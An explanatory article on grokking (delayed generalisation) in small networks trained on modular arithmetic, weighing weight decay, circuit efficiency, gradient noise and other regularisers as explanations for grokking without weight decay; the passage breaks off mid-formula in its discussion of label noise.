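# Why grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay

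## Grokking and the explanation that depends on weight decay

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network: the network fits its training data early but only much later starts to give correct answers on new examples, with no change to the data or the training procedure. Usually, generalisation improves along with the fit to the training data or never comes. In grokking, it can take a thousand times as many training steps as the fit. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named the effect in *Grokking*. The best-known explanation relies on weight decay, a rule that slightly shrinks all of a network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) at each training step. But some networks grok without weight decay, and it is not obvious how the explanation could apply to them.

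The usual test bed is modular arithmetic. On a clock with 97 hours numbered 0 to 96, 90 + 10 makes 3, because the count starts again at 0 after 96. A table of a + b (mod 97) for every pair of these numbers has 97 rows and 97 columns, which gives 9,409 equations. Power and colleagues chose a fraction of such equations at random as training data and held back the rest as test data, so the task is to fill in the missing cells of a table. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input marks 4 as the neighbour of 5, so the network has to learn the table's structure from the cells it is given.

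Their networks were small transformers (the design behind today's language models) with two layers and about 400,000 weights. The best-known run trained a network on division modulo 97, using half the table as training data. Accuracy on the training data neared 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the test data stayed around chance, about one right answer in 97, until roughly step 100,000, and took nearly a million steps to catch up. This run had no weight decay, which is a problem for the explanation that later became standard.

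The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, composing permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. With large training sets, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together.

### Accuracy, loss and optimisers

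Accuracy is the share of right answers. Training works on a different number, the loss, and the two can come apart. A classifier gives every possible answer a raw score, its logit, and picks the answer with the highest one. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, turns the logits into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. For a single example this comes to

log(1 + Σ exp(wrong logit − right logit)),

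where the sum runs over all the wrong answers. Take a task with 113 possible answers and let every wrong logit be 0. With a right logit of 5 the loss is about 0.56. With 10 it is about 0.005, and with 20 about 0.0000002. Accuracy is perfect in all three cases. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, prove the general point: once a network has every training answer right, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 lowers the cross-entropy further. So under this loss, perfect accuracy does not stop the weights from changing. The push towards larger logits only gets weaker.

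Squared error, by contrast, is the squared distance between the network's outputs and fixed targets, for instance 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Once the outputs match the targets, the loss is exactly zero, and making the outputs larger would increase it.

Training uses gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and each step moves the weights the opposite way by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Full-batch training computes the gradient on all the training data. Minibatch training uses a random sample at each step, which takes less computation but adds a random error, called gradient noise, to every update. Adam, a very common optimiser in grokking experiments, also rescales each weight's step using a running record of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with tiny gradients may still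 change a lot.

AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. It does this separately from Adam's own update. In plain gradient descent, shrinking the weights this way is equivalent to adding a penalty on their squared size to the loss. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two methods are not equivalent under Adam, because Adam rescales the whole gradient, including the part that comes from the penalty.

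Weight decay is a form of explicit regularisation, which means deliberately adding a penalty or disturbance to training. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, is another. Implicit regularisation is a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others because of the optimiser, the loss or the starting weights, with no added penalty. For example, in linear regression with more weights than data points, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the one with the smallest weights, even though the loss doesn't penalise large weights.

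### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a grokking network as two mechanisms, or circuits, that run in parallel and add their logits. The memorising circuit stores training answers individually and produces confident wrong answers on other inputs. The generalising circuit computes the underlying rule. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already reverse-engineered this circuit for modular addition. It turns each number into a rotation, combines the rotations for a and b, and gives each candidate answer c a logit that is a sum of terms cos(ω(a + b − c)) for a few frequencies ω. These terms all reach their maximum when c is the right answer.

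The loss in this account has two parts:

total loss = cross-entropy + α · ½‖θ‖²

θ stands for all the weights, ‖θ‖ for their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and α for the strength of the weight decay. The first part falls as the logits grow, but larger logits normally require larger weights. These increase the second part, so training settles where the two effects balance.

A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given parameter norm. If the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit, shifting some norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one can lower the weight decay penalty without changing the training logits. Gradient descent makes this shift because it reduces the total loss, even though the cross-entropy on the training data is already close to zero.

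The memorising circuit grows first and takes training accuracy to 100%. The generalising circuit grows more slowly, and for a long time its logits are too small to outweigh the memorising circuit's on the test data. As the generalising circuit gets stronger, weight decay shrinks the memorising circuit, and eventually the correct answers on the test data have higher logits than the wrong ones. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so test accuracy jumps even though the circuits change gradually.

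Varma and colleagues built a minimal simulation to check that these ingredients suffice. Each circuit is a fixed lookup table with a learned strength, and each strength is the product of two numbers. The gradient for either number is proportional to the other, so a strength grows very slowly at first if both numbers start near zero. The generalising circuit had a starting factor of 0.005, compared with 1 for the memorising circuit, and its norm at equal output was 1, compared with 2. The generalising circuit became noticeable only around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising one, so the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When they raised the generalising circuit's norm to 4, the test loss never fell. When both circuits started at the same speed, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

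That demonstration used a model built to contain the ingredients, and real networks are messier. In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Varma called the assumption of independent circuits "completely unrealistic", because much of a network's norm is in the same weights when it memorises and when it later generalises. It is also an open question why the generalising circuit grows slowly. In the interview, Varma repeats a guess from a blog post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris that this circuit has several parts that do little until all of them are in place, whereas each memorised answer helps on its own.

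### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues argue that the generalising circuit is more efficient when the training set is large enough. A circuit that computes the rule already gets any added equation right, so it does not have to change. A memorising circuit has to store another answer, and so needs a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits. Its efficiency therefore drops as the dataset grows, while the generalising circuit's stays the same. Memorising is surely more efficient with only a handful of examples, so the two circuits are equally efficient at some larger size, called the critical dataset size. Weight decay leads to generalisation above this size and to memorisation below it.

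They tested both halves of the argument. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which could only memorise, needed a larger norm to produce the same logit. Networks that had generalised from large datasets needed about the same norm at every dataset size. Both sets of results varied considerably with the random starting weights.

The more striking test reverses grokking. Below the critical dataset size, memorising is more efficient than generalising, so a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalise if it is trained further on a dataset that small. If the critical size depends only on which circuit is more efficient, the strength of weight decay should not affect it, provided there is some. Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 equations of addition modulo 113 and then continued on small subsets. Below a certain subset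 size, test accuracy dropped almost to zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, an effect they named ungrokking. The threshold was sharp, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay nearly coincided.

Varma argued in the AXRP interview that rival accounts do not easily explain this result. If grokking were simply the moment when a network finds the right representation, or stumbles on it in a random walk, then removing training examples afterward should not make the network lose it. The result is good evidence that efficiency matters in networks with weight decay.

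Varma and colleagues concede that a single critical size is an oversimplification. They expected that some networks trained near it might end with a mixture of both circuits and middling test accuracy, and at least 6 of 200 runs clearly did. But a run from random weights needed about 2,000 equations to end at roughly 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already generalised fully settled at that level with 800 to 1,000. The outcome depends on the path of training as well as the final balance between the circuits.

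### What remains as weight decay goes to zero

This explanation depends entirely on the penalty term. When α is zero in the simulation, the training loss depends only on the sum of the two strengths. A network that only memorises then has the same loss as one that only generalises with the same total strength, so replacing one with the other does not lower the loss.

Varma and colleagues call this reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since others had already observed grokking without weight decay, though it was slower and often much harder to produce. They think their explanation is correct but incomplete. They conjecture that at least one other effect also favours the generalising circuit, and suggest the implicit regularisation of gradient descent, which includes a tendency towards large margins (wide gaps between the right answer's score and the highest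 wrong answer's score, relative to the size of the weights). The speed of the transition would then depend on the sum of this effect and weight decay.

Varma and colleagues give no formula, but the simplest version would be a speed proportional to λ + r, where λ is the weight decay and r is the unknown implicit part. The delay is then proportional to 1/(λ + r). While λ is much larger than r, halving the weight decay roughly doubles the delay. Once λ is much smaller than r, the delay levels off near a value proportional to 1/r. This fits the two facts they had to reconcile, that grokking takes longer as weight decay shrinks and that it can still happen at zero, but almost any small positive r would fit them equally well. They leave open what r consists of and why it should act in the same direction as weight decay.

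How much depends on r is clearer from a theorem by Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. They study gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, where the weights w follow

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw,

with F as the training loss and ∇F as its gradient. For very small λ, they prove, the path splits into two phases. In the first, weight decay is too weak to matter, and the weights go where they would have gone without it. In an oversized network that is typically a point on the zero-loss set, the collection of all weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. There ∇F vanishes. In the second phase, at times of order 1/λ, weight decay moves the weights slowly along this set towards a smaller norm.

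Weight decay can produce a simple form of grokking in a linear model with two weights. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the only training example be the input (1, 1) with target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly. Suppose the first phase ends at (5, −3). The loss then keeps the sum close to 2 but doesn't constrain the difference between the weights, which weight decay shrinks as e^(−λt). The weights drift towards (1, 1), and the output for a new input (1, 0) drifts from 5 towards 1. If the true rule weighs both inputs equally, the model fits the training example almost perfectly throughout but improves on new data only later, as in grokking. The difference halves about every 700 units of time when λ = 0.001 and about every 700,000 when λ = 0.000001. When λ = 0, the weights stay at (5, −3).

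Boursier and colleagues' proof concerns norms, and a smaller norm need not mean better answers on new data. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, address generalisation directly for one simple model, ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights. They prove that the model fits the training data early, still generalises badly long after that, and eventually generalises well. Their lower bound on the time to generalisation grows as 1/λ, so the delay grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

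Real networks trained on modular addition follow the same timescale, at least over the range measured so far. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) trained simple networks on an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates (η) and decay strengths (λ), and transformers on a 42 × 45 grid. In both, the time to generalisation was inversely proportional to ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, the main settings of both Power and colleagues and Varma and colleagues, 1/(ηλ) is 1,000 steps. With weight decay of 0.001, it is a million. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, measured the same scaling and explains that weight decay is the "sole restoring force" along directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. However, the timing can't be used to infer what changes inside the network, since Pracher and colleagues note that linear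 models, which learn no new features, follow the same law.

Grokking does not strictly require the total weight norm to fall. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the norm fixed throughout training, and the networks grokked at every value tested. The delay grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling with each increase of a tenth of the critical norm. Grokking at a fixed norm need not count against circuit efficiency, because the more efficient circuit still produces larger logits and a lower cross-entropy at that norm.

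Some networks grok without weight decay, although the 1/λ law, taken literally, implies that none should, so something else must move their weights. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the weights would settle at a finite point without weight decay. That assumption fails for cross-entropy on data that the network can classify perfectly, because the weights keep growing. The theorem also describes smooth, noiseless descent, while real optimisers take finite and often random steps. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, regression cannot grok without weight decay, but Andrey Gromov had reported grokking with squared error and no regularisation in 2023.

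*Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun et al., 2023) shows a small network, trained without weight decay, that begins to generalise and then goes back to memorising. Continued change in the network is therefore not enough to explain grokking. Any explanation of grokking without weight decay has to account for both what keeps the network changing once training accuracy is perfect and why it changes towards generalisation.

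## Transformers on modular arithmetic with weight decay switched off

Power and colleagues turned off weight decay in the best-known grokking run to show how late generalisation can begin. In most of their experiments they used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 and stopped after 100,000 steps. For this run they used Adam without weight decay and allowed a million steps. If they had stopped at 100,000, test accuracy would have been only about to rise or just starting to, and the network would have seemed only to memorise.

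While test accuracy stayed near chance, test loss rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000, as the network became more confident in its wrong answers, and then fell. Power and colleagues reported that late generalisation was typical of their tasks, not just division, when the training set was only just large enough for the network to learn the operation within the training budget.

They list no other change to their standard settings, which were no dropout, no added noise and 512 equations per gradient. The training set had 4,656 equations, so one pass took about nine steps, and 100,000 steps made roughly 11,000 passes. The run therefore had no explicit regularisation, but its gradients were noisy throughout because each used only part of the training set.

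### Nine training methods on one task

Power and colleagues also compared nine training methods on the composition of permutations. Five objects can be arranged in 120 orders, so the full table has 14,400 equations. For each method, they varied the share of the table used for training and ran three seeds, which fix random choices such as the starting weights. They recorded the best test accuracy within 100,000 steps. Every method reached 100% training accuracy after 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

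Two of the methods used weight decay, one towards zero as usual and the other towards the starting weights. The other seven used Adam without it:

- minibatches, at three different learning rates
- full batches
- full batches, with a random number added to every weight's update
- dropout of 10%
- small random errors in the weights whenever the network computed an answer

Weight decay towards zero had by far the largest effect, more than halving the training data the network needed compared with most of the other methods. Noise also helped, whether from minibatches or from random numbers added to the weights or updates. The network generalised only when the learning rate was within a range of about a factor of ten.

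The full-batch runs without added noise matter most here because they had no weight decay and no randomness after the starting weights were set. Some of them still generalised when the training set was large, so generalisation on this task doesn't require weight decay or noise. These runs don't quite establish grokking, because the comparison recorded the networks' accuracy but not how long they took to reach it, and the delay before generalisation tends to vanish with large training sets.

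The noise on the updates had a standard deviation equal to the learning rate (0.001 by default), about the size of a typical Adam step. Over 100,000 steps, this noise alone would move each weight by about 0.3 in a random direction. Power and colleagues conjectured that minibatch noise causes grokking by moving the network to flatter or simpler solutions, and later work on gradient noise develops this idea.

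Weight decay towards the starting weights was almost as effective as weight decay towards zero. Power and colleagues concluded that weight decay helps partly, but not entirely, because weights near zero suit these tasks. The result is compatible with the circuit efficiency explanation if efficiency means the size of the logits for a given distance from the starting weights. The penalty then favours whichever circuit needs the smallest change to the weights, even if the total weight norm is not especially small.

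### Networks that did not grok

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, got the opposite result with a one-layer transformer. They trained it on addition modulo 113 with full-batch AdamW, using 30% of the addition table for training. With a weight decay of 1, it memorised the training data within about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data, each a single step here) and generalised after around 10,000. Without weight decay, a typical run did not grok within their usual 40,000 epochs. They plot only one seed, but say more generally that their networks did not grok on this task without some form of regularisation.

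They also looked for progress that test accuracy might not show. The generalising circuit relies on a few rotation frequencies, so they removed these frequencies from the logits and recomputed the training loss, a measure they call excluded loss. In networks with weight decay, excluded loss starts to rise thousands of epochs before test accuracy does, because the network increasingly depends on those frequencies. Without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise, so the network seems not to have formed a generalising circuit, even one outweighed by the memorising circuit.

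Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, tested more seeds, but on a network simpler than a transformer, with two fully connected hidden layers and no attention. They trained it on 60% of the addition table modulo 31. None of five seeds grokked within 15,000 full-batch epochs without weight decay, while all five did with weight decay anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.003.

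The networks without weight decay ended with a test accuracy of zero, while random guessing would get about 1 in 31 answers right, or roughly 12 of the 384 held-out equations. This is probably because each answer appears exactly once in every row and column of an addition table, so every training equation that shares a number with a held-out one, in the same position, has a different answer. A network that relies on such equations systematically gets the held-out ones wrong.

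Sager and colleagues also measured the norm of the part of the weights that can change slightly without affecting the training outputs. Weight decay is supposed to shrink this part once the network fits its training data. Between epochs 300 and 750, its norm fell from 31.3 to 22.9 with the weakest weight decay, but rose from 36.0 to 37.3 without weight decay. So no implicit effect was shrinking this part in place of weight decay during those epochs.

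### A success rate of 20%

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with only 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10, after a short training run on ordinary text. The training data were 80 of the 100 possible sums, in minibatches of 16. Without weight decay, 20% of runs grokked, compared with 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.

Ootani reports ten seeds for each setting, but ten runs cannot produce the 27% rate given for a weight decay of 0.01. The 90% rate given for 0.1 also conflicts with a figure caption, according to which all ten seeds grokked. Larger experiments in the same work settle both rates, with 86 of 100 runs grokking at 0.1 and 74 of 300 at 0.01. There is no such check for zero weight decay. If the 20% rate there comes from ten runs, only two networks grokked, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to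 51%. Even so, the difference between the rates at zero and 0.1 is too large to be chance.

The runs with a weight decay of 0.01 offer indirect evidence about training without weight decay. At Ootani's learning rate of 0.003, that decay shrinks a weight by only about a fifth over 7,500 steps, roughly the maximum run length. It probably made little difference, and about a quarter of the 300 networks still passed the test. A true rate of around 20% with no weight decay is therefore plausible.

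It is less clear whether these networks grokked in the usual sense. Ootani counts any run whose best test accuracy reaches 70%. The sums 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 are separate examples, so a network that memorised the training sums and learned to ignore the order of the numbers would get about 73% of the held-out sums right. The share of runs that count as grokking at zero weight decay stays at 20% when the threshold is raised to 80%, which makes it less likely that they passed this way but does not rule it out. The runs that Ootani describes in detail, which had a weight decay of 0.1, also showed little delay, with training accuracy only slightly ahead of test accuracy when both rose.

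The outcome of a single run also depended on rounding errors. Ootani repeated the 300 runs at 0.01 with a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers and hence how it rounds them. This reversed the outcome for 49 seeds, although the overall success rate barely changed. For a network this sensitive, comparing one run with weight decay to one without would be unreliable.

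### What a finite budget can rule out

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Work | Network | Task and share used for training | Examples per step | Steps | Result without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | Division mod 97, 50% | 512 | 1,000,000 | Grokked, starting near step 100,000 |
| Power and colleagues | Two-layer transformer | Permutations, varied | All | 100,000 | Some generalisation with large training sets |
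| Nanda and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Addition mod 113, 30% | All | 40,000 | No grokking |
| Sager and colleagues | Two hidden layers, no attention | Addition mod 31, 60% | All | 15,000 | 0 of 5 seeds grokked |
| Ootani | Two-layer transformer, pretrained | Addition mod 10, 80% | 16 | Up to about 7,500 | 20% of runs reached 70% test accuracy |

The most obvious difference is the length of training. The two experiments that found no grokking stopped after 15,000 and 40,000 steps, while the test accuracy of Power and colleagues' network only began to rise at step 100,000. The tasks and networks differ, so the step counts are not strictly comparable, but the absence of grokking in these shorter runs does not contradict grokking that took several hundred thousand steps.

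A failed run can still set a limit on how strong the implicit effects are. Suppose again that the delay is proportional to 1/(λ + r), with r as the implicit part. If a network with weight decay λ groks at time T, and the same network without weight decay still has not grokked at time kT, then

(λ + r)/r > k, and so r < λ/(k − 1).

Nanda and colleagues' network grokked at about 10,000 epochs with λ = 1 but had not grokked by 40,000 epochs without weight decay, so k is 4 and r is less than a third. Sager and colleagues' networks reached 95% test accuracy within 1,500 epochs with a weight decay of 0.001, so k is at least 10 and r is less than about a ninth of that weight decay. This second limit is rougher because they added the decay term to the gradient before Adam rescaled it, so the simple formula may not hold.

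The excluded loss tightens the first limit. With weight decay, the generalising circuit formed between about epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400. An implicit effect a tenth as strong should have completed over 40% of the circuit's formation by epoch 40,000, and the excluded loss should then have risen visibly. Any effect that favours generalisation in this network without weight decay must therefore be quite weak. But a weak effect could be enough for grokking in a longer run. If r is a hundredth, the formula gives a delay of about a million steps, the maximum that Power and colleagues allowed.

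In a short training run, a small amount of weight decay can look the same as none. When Sager and colleagues used AdamW, the network grokked within 20,000 epochs at a weight decay of 1 but not at 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. Nanda and colleagues report a similar slowdown, but they give the grokking time as 3,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3. This contradicts their statement that less weight decay means slower grokking, so they evidently swapped the two numbers. If 0.3 took 20,000 epochs, then 0.1 should take about 60,000, and their 40,000-epoch limit would have been too low to show grokking.

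Variation between random seeds adds another uncertainty. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a small network on addition modulo 97 from five seeds, with weight decay on. Three grokked by step 34,000, one grokked at step 212,000, and one had not grokked when training ended at step 400,000. With a limit of 200,000 steps, the fourth would also have counted as a failure. They conclude that too little weight decay prevents generalisation, but a finite experiment can only show that generalisation did not happen before training ended. Five failures would not prove that grokking is rare, either. If 45% of networks grokked within the step limit, all five seeds would still fail about one time in 20.

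A growing weight norm may be one reason why networks without weight decay take so long to grok. The exponential law in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* implies that a network held 25% above the critical norm would need about 6.5 times as long to grok. Someone who trains for a fixed number of steps could easily mistake that delay for a permanent failure. Training on cross-entropy without weight decay keeps increasing the norm, so the wait could lengthen as training goes on. This is an extrapolation, since the paper's experiments held the norm constant.

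More training steps would not make every network generalize. For example, if rounding error makes the computed gradient exactly zero, further steps leave the weights unchanged.

The size of the training set may matter as much as the length of training. Nanda and colleagues used 30% of the table in their test without weight decay. That is close to 20%, where their networks did not grok within 40,000 epochs even with weight decay. Power and colleagues used half the table, which is a much easier setting.

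The experiments also differ in depth and batch size. Nanda and colleagues often saw slingshots (cycles of loss spikes under Adam) in two-layer transformers, but many of their one-layer transformers had none. They suggest that these spikes may act as implicit regularisation when there is no weight decay. Their one-layer network also trained on full batches, so it lacked the gradient noise in Power and colleagues' division run. Existing results cannot separate these factors, but an experiment that changed only one at a time, over a million steps, could do so.

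### Substitutes for weight decay

A network trained without weight decay may still have another explicit regulariser, such as dropout. Nanda and colleagues applied dropout to the neurons in one part of such a network. With a dropout probability of 0.2 or 0.5, all three seeds grokked. Their test accuracy was about 99.6% at 0.2 and above 99.95% at 0.5.

The circuits in these networks were less tidy than those in networks trained with weight decay. A few cosine waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits in the main network with weight decay, compared with 86–89% in the networks with dropout of 0.5 and 71–74% in those with dropout of 0.2. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the dropout networks needed more training, and that dropout requires some redundancy because it may remove any neuron at a given step.

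They also tried an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. No network grokked with it. They suggest this is because dropout and weight decay both spread a computation over many neurons, as the rotation-based circuit requires, while an L1 penalty concentrates it in a few.

A simpler explanation may be that Nanda and colleagues' penalties were too strong for the network to learn the task, in which case weaker ones could have worked. They used strengths of 1, 10 and 100. If the penalty was the plain sum of all absolute weights, it pushed every weight towards zero with a gradient of at least 1, far larger than the typical gradient of the cross-entropy.

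Other evidence suggests that penalties of this type can cause grokking. According to the summary in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Notsawo and colleagues produced it by regularising towards sparsity (few non-zero weights) and towards low rank (weight matrices built from a few simple patterns) in *Grokking beyond the Euclidean norm of model parameters* (2025). The usual weight norm often grew while their networks generalised. They also found that extra depth alone could induce grokking without explicit regularisation.

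The linear model with two weights that must add up to 2 shows why the choice of penalty should depend on the task. Weight decay moved the weights from (5, −3) to (1, 1). A small L1 penalty would move them only as far as (2, 0), because beyond that point lowering the first weight raises the second by the same amount and leaves the sum of their absolute values unchanged. Weight decay therefore reaches the true rule and the L1 penalty does not if the rule weighs both inputs equally, while the reverse is true if only the first input matters. In both cases the model fits its training example long before its weights match the rule.

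Limiting the weight norm may also substitute for weight decay. *Omnigrok*, a 2023 paper by Ziming Liu and colleagues, argued that networks generalise when their weight norm is moderate, which can be achieved through weight decay or by changing the scale of the starting weights. On this account, large starting weights delay generalisation because the network can fit the training data while its norm is still too high, and weight decay must then reduce the norm.

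The fixed-norm networks in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* grokked without any such fall. Weight decay was nominally on in these runs, but the fixed norm had taken over its role and left it with almost no effect. At the standard settings, weight decay shrank all the weight matrices by 0.1% per step, and the procedure that held the norm fixed then scaled them back up. The only lasting effect was to make each update about 0.1% larger relative to the weights.

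Sager and colleagues trained their small network without any weight decay, using Nero, an optimiser that rescales each neuron's gradient and holds the norm of its incoming weights fixed. The network grokked with all three seeds. The delay was 4,450 to 7,000 epochs, compared with 1,300 to 1,550 for Adam with weight decay, although Nero's learning rate was ten times as high. As in the other fixed-norm runs, circuit efficiency can still favour generalisation here.

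Power and colleagues' division run had no limit on the norm of its weights and used no dropout or penalty. After the first step, the only randomness came from the choice of equations for each minibatch.

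## Gradient noise and movement among zero-loss solutions

The random choice of equations for each minibatch may itself have moved Power and colleagues' network from memorising to generalising. Once a network fits its training data, the gradient averaged over all the data is close to zero, but the gradients of individual minibatches can still differ from it and keep changing the weights. An oversized network can fit the same data with many different weight settings, so this noise could change the weights a lot without raising the training loss much.

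### A random walk among solutions

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) gives the usual condition for the zero-loss set to be a smooth surface. Under this condition, each training example removes one dimension from the set of possible weights for a network with one output. If such a network has 10,000 weights and fits 1,000 examples, its weights can still move in 9,000 dimensions without changing any of its training outputs.

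In the simplest noise explanation of grokking, the weights take a random walk over the surface of zero-loss solutions. Training first brings them to a roughly arbitrary point on this surface, probably one where the network memorises the training data. Noise then moves them until they happen to reach a region where the network computes the rule, and the time this takes is the delay before generalisation. In a smaller network, the zero-loss set may consist of disconnected pieces, in which case the walk would never leave the first piece it reached. Weight decay would shorten the search by confining it to small weights, provided that the generalising solutions have small weights.

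Kozyrev (2024), in *How to explain grokking*, models the process as Brownian motion, a form of random movement. The typical distance covered grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as many steps lead only ten times as far. Power and colleagues' network fitted its training data within 1,000 steps and began to generalise around step 100,000. Under this model, such a long delay need not mean that the generalising solution is far away.

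Kozyrev also compares generalisation to a chemical reaction driven by entropy. Such a reaction happens because its products can be arranged in more ways than its reactants, even if their energy is no lower. In a network, loss corresponds to energy, and entropy measures how many weight settings share a property. Loss is constant across the zero-loss set, so a long enough walk there would spend most of its time in the kind of solution that takes up the most volume.

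A random walk among zero-loss solutions would help explain why more training data shortens the delay. Each new equation rules out the memorising solutions that get it wrong but none of the solutions that compute the rule, so the generalising share of the zero-loss set grows. But circuit efficiency also explains the effect of more data, so the effect doesn't favour the random walk over circuit efficiency.

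The same idea has a Bayesian form. If all weight settings are equally plausible before training, the data rule out those that do not fit and leave the rest equally plausible. A long enough random walk would amount to drawing a sample from the remaining settings. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue that minibatch training approaches a modified version of this distribution, with more probability on the regions that training can easily reach.

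Their measurements are evidence against plain Brownian motion. They trained small networks to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, and the weights at first moved faster than a random walk and later more slowly. They describe the late movement as diffusion through a porous material, in which distance grows as t^(1/ν) with ν of at least 2. If ν were 4, going ten times as far would take 10,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many for Brownian motion. Similar slowing during a grokking plateau would make a blind search much less likely to succeed, though this experiment didn't use a grokking task.

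### Why a network stays generalised

A random walk that can enter the generalising region should also be able to leave it, but networks rarely do. Varma and colleagues often trained networks far beyond the point of grokking, and the networks kept their test accuracy as long as the training data stayed the same. Something may prevent a network from leaving, but that would make it hard to explain ungrokking, in which a network loses test accuracy when training continues on a small subset of the data.

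The entropy version can avoid this dilemma because a smaller training set allows many more memorising solutions, which the walk could drift into. But for test accuracy to stay near 100%, generalising solutions would have to fill nearly all of the zero-loss set, and a random walk should reach such a large region quickly. A long delay would therefore also require something to separate the memorising solutions from the rest, such as a narrow passage or a barrier.

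Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a barrier in the loss. Minibatch noise has to push the network over it, much as heat lets molecules get over an energy barrier. The effective temperature is proportional to η/B, the learning rate divided by the number of examples in a minibatch. The typical escape time τ then follows

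ln τ = constant + (barrier height)/(temperature),

so a modest change in the noise can change the delay enormously.

They tested this on a three-layer linear network with 170 weights and two features to learn. From random starting weights, the network learned both within about ten epochs. When it started from weights that captured only one feature, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other. When it started from weights that captured neither, it took more than 10,000. With only 25 training examples, the test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. Across a tenfold range of learning rates, the logarithm of the escape time closely fitted the predicted straight line.

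However, this barrier comes from weight decay. If s is how strongly the network expresses a feature and a is the correct strength, the loss for that feature is ½(s − a)² plus a penalty proportional to s^(2/3). Near s = 0, the penalty rises more steeply than the error falls, which traps the network at zero. Without the penalty, the loss falls all the way from s = 0 to s = a. The experiments show how noise and weight decay can together produce a delay, but this mechanism cannot explain grokking without weight decay.

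Other kinds of barrier might not need a penalty. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, Noa Rubin and colleagues proposed an entropy barrier, in which the path to the generalising solution is narrow rather than uphill. Xiaotian Zhang and colleagues later looked for such a barrier, found none, and compared grokking to the slow settling of glass.

### How noise can produce a steady drift

Noise may also favour some solutions over others, even though its average is zero. Picture the zero-loss set as the floor of a valley that is wider at one end. Let s be the position along the floor, x the distance from it, and

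loss = ½h(s)x²,

where h(s) is the sharpness at s. The slope of the loss along the valley is ½h′(s)x². On the floor itself this is zero, but noise keeps knocking the weights off it. A displacement to either side gives the same x², so the effects of the two add up instead of cancelling. Gradient descent then moves the weights, on average, towards smaller h, where the valley is wider.

If generalising solutions are flatter than memorising ones, this drift would lead a network to them and keep it there. This would explain why networks rarely lose their ability to generalise, without assuming a barrier or a lucky search.

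Li and colleagues showed that, for plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, movement away from the zero-loss solutions settles into a steady pattern after about 1/η steps. Drift among those solutions is much slower, taking about 1/η² steps to cover a substantial distance. Ignoring constants that depend on the network and the noise, these timescales are 100 and 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps at 0.001. The second pair resembles the timescales in Power and colleagues' division run, which used a learning rate of 0.001. The match may be a coincidence, because they used Adam, which the theorem does not cover.

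The kind of noise determines how the weights move along the zero-loss set. Noise of equal strength in every direction produces both Brownian motion along the set and a drift towards flatter parts of it. Label noise, which makes a new random change to an example's correct answer every time training uses that example, produces only the drift. To first order, label noise moves the weights only in directions that affect the training outputs, so it does not push them along the zero-loss set directly.

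Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, identified what label noise minimises under squared error. For a network f with n training examples, it is

(1/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

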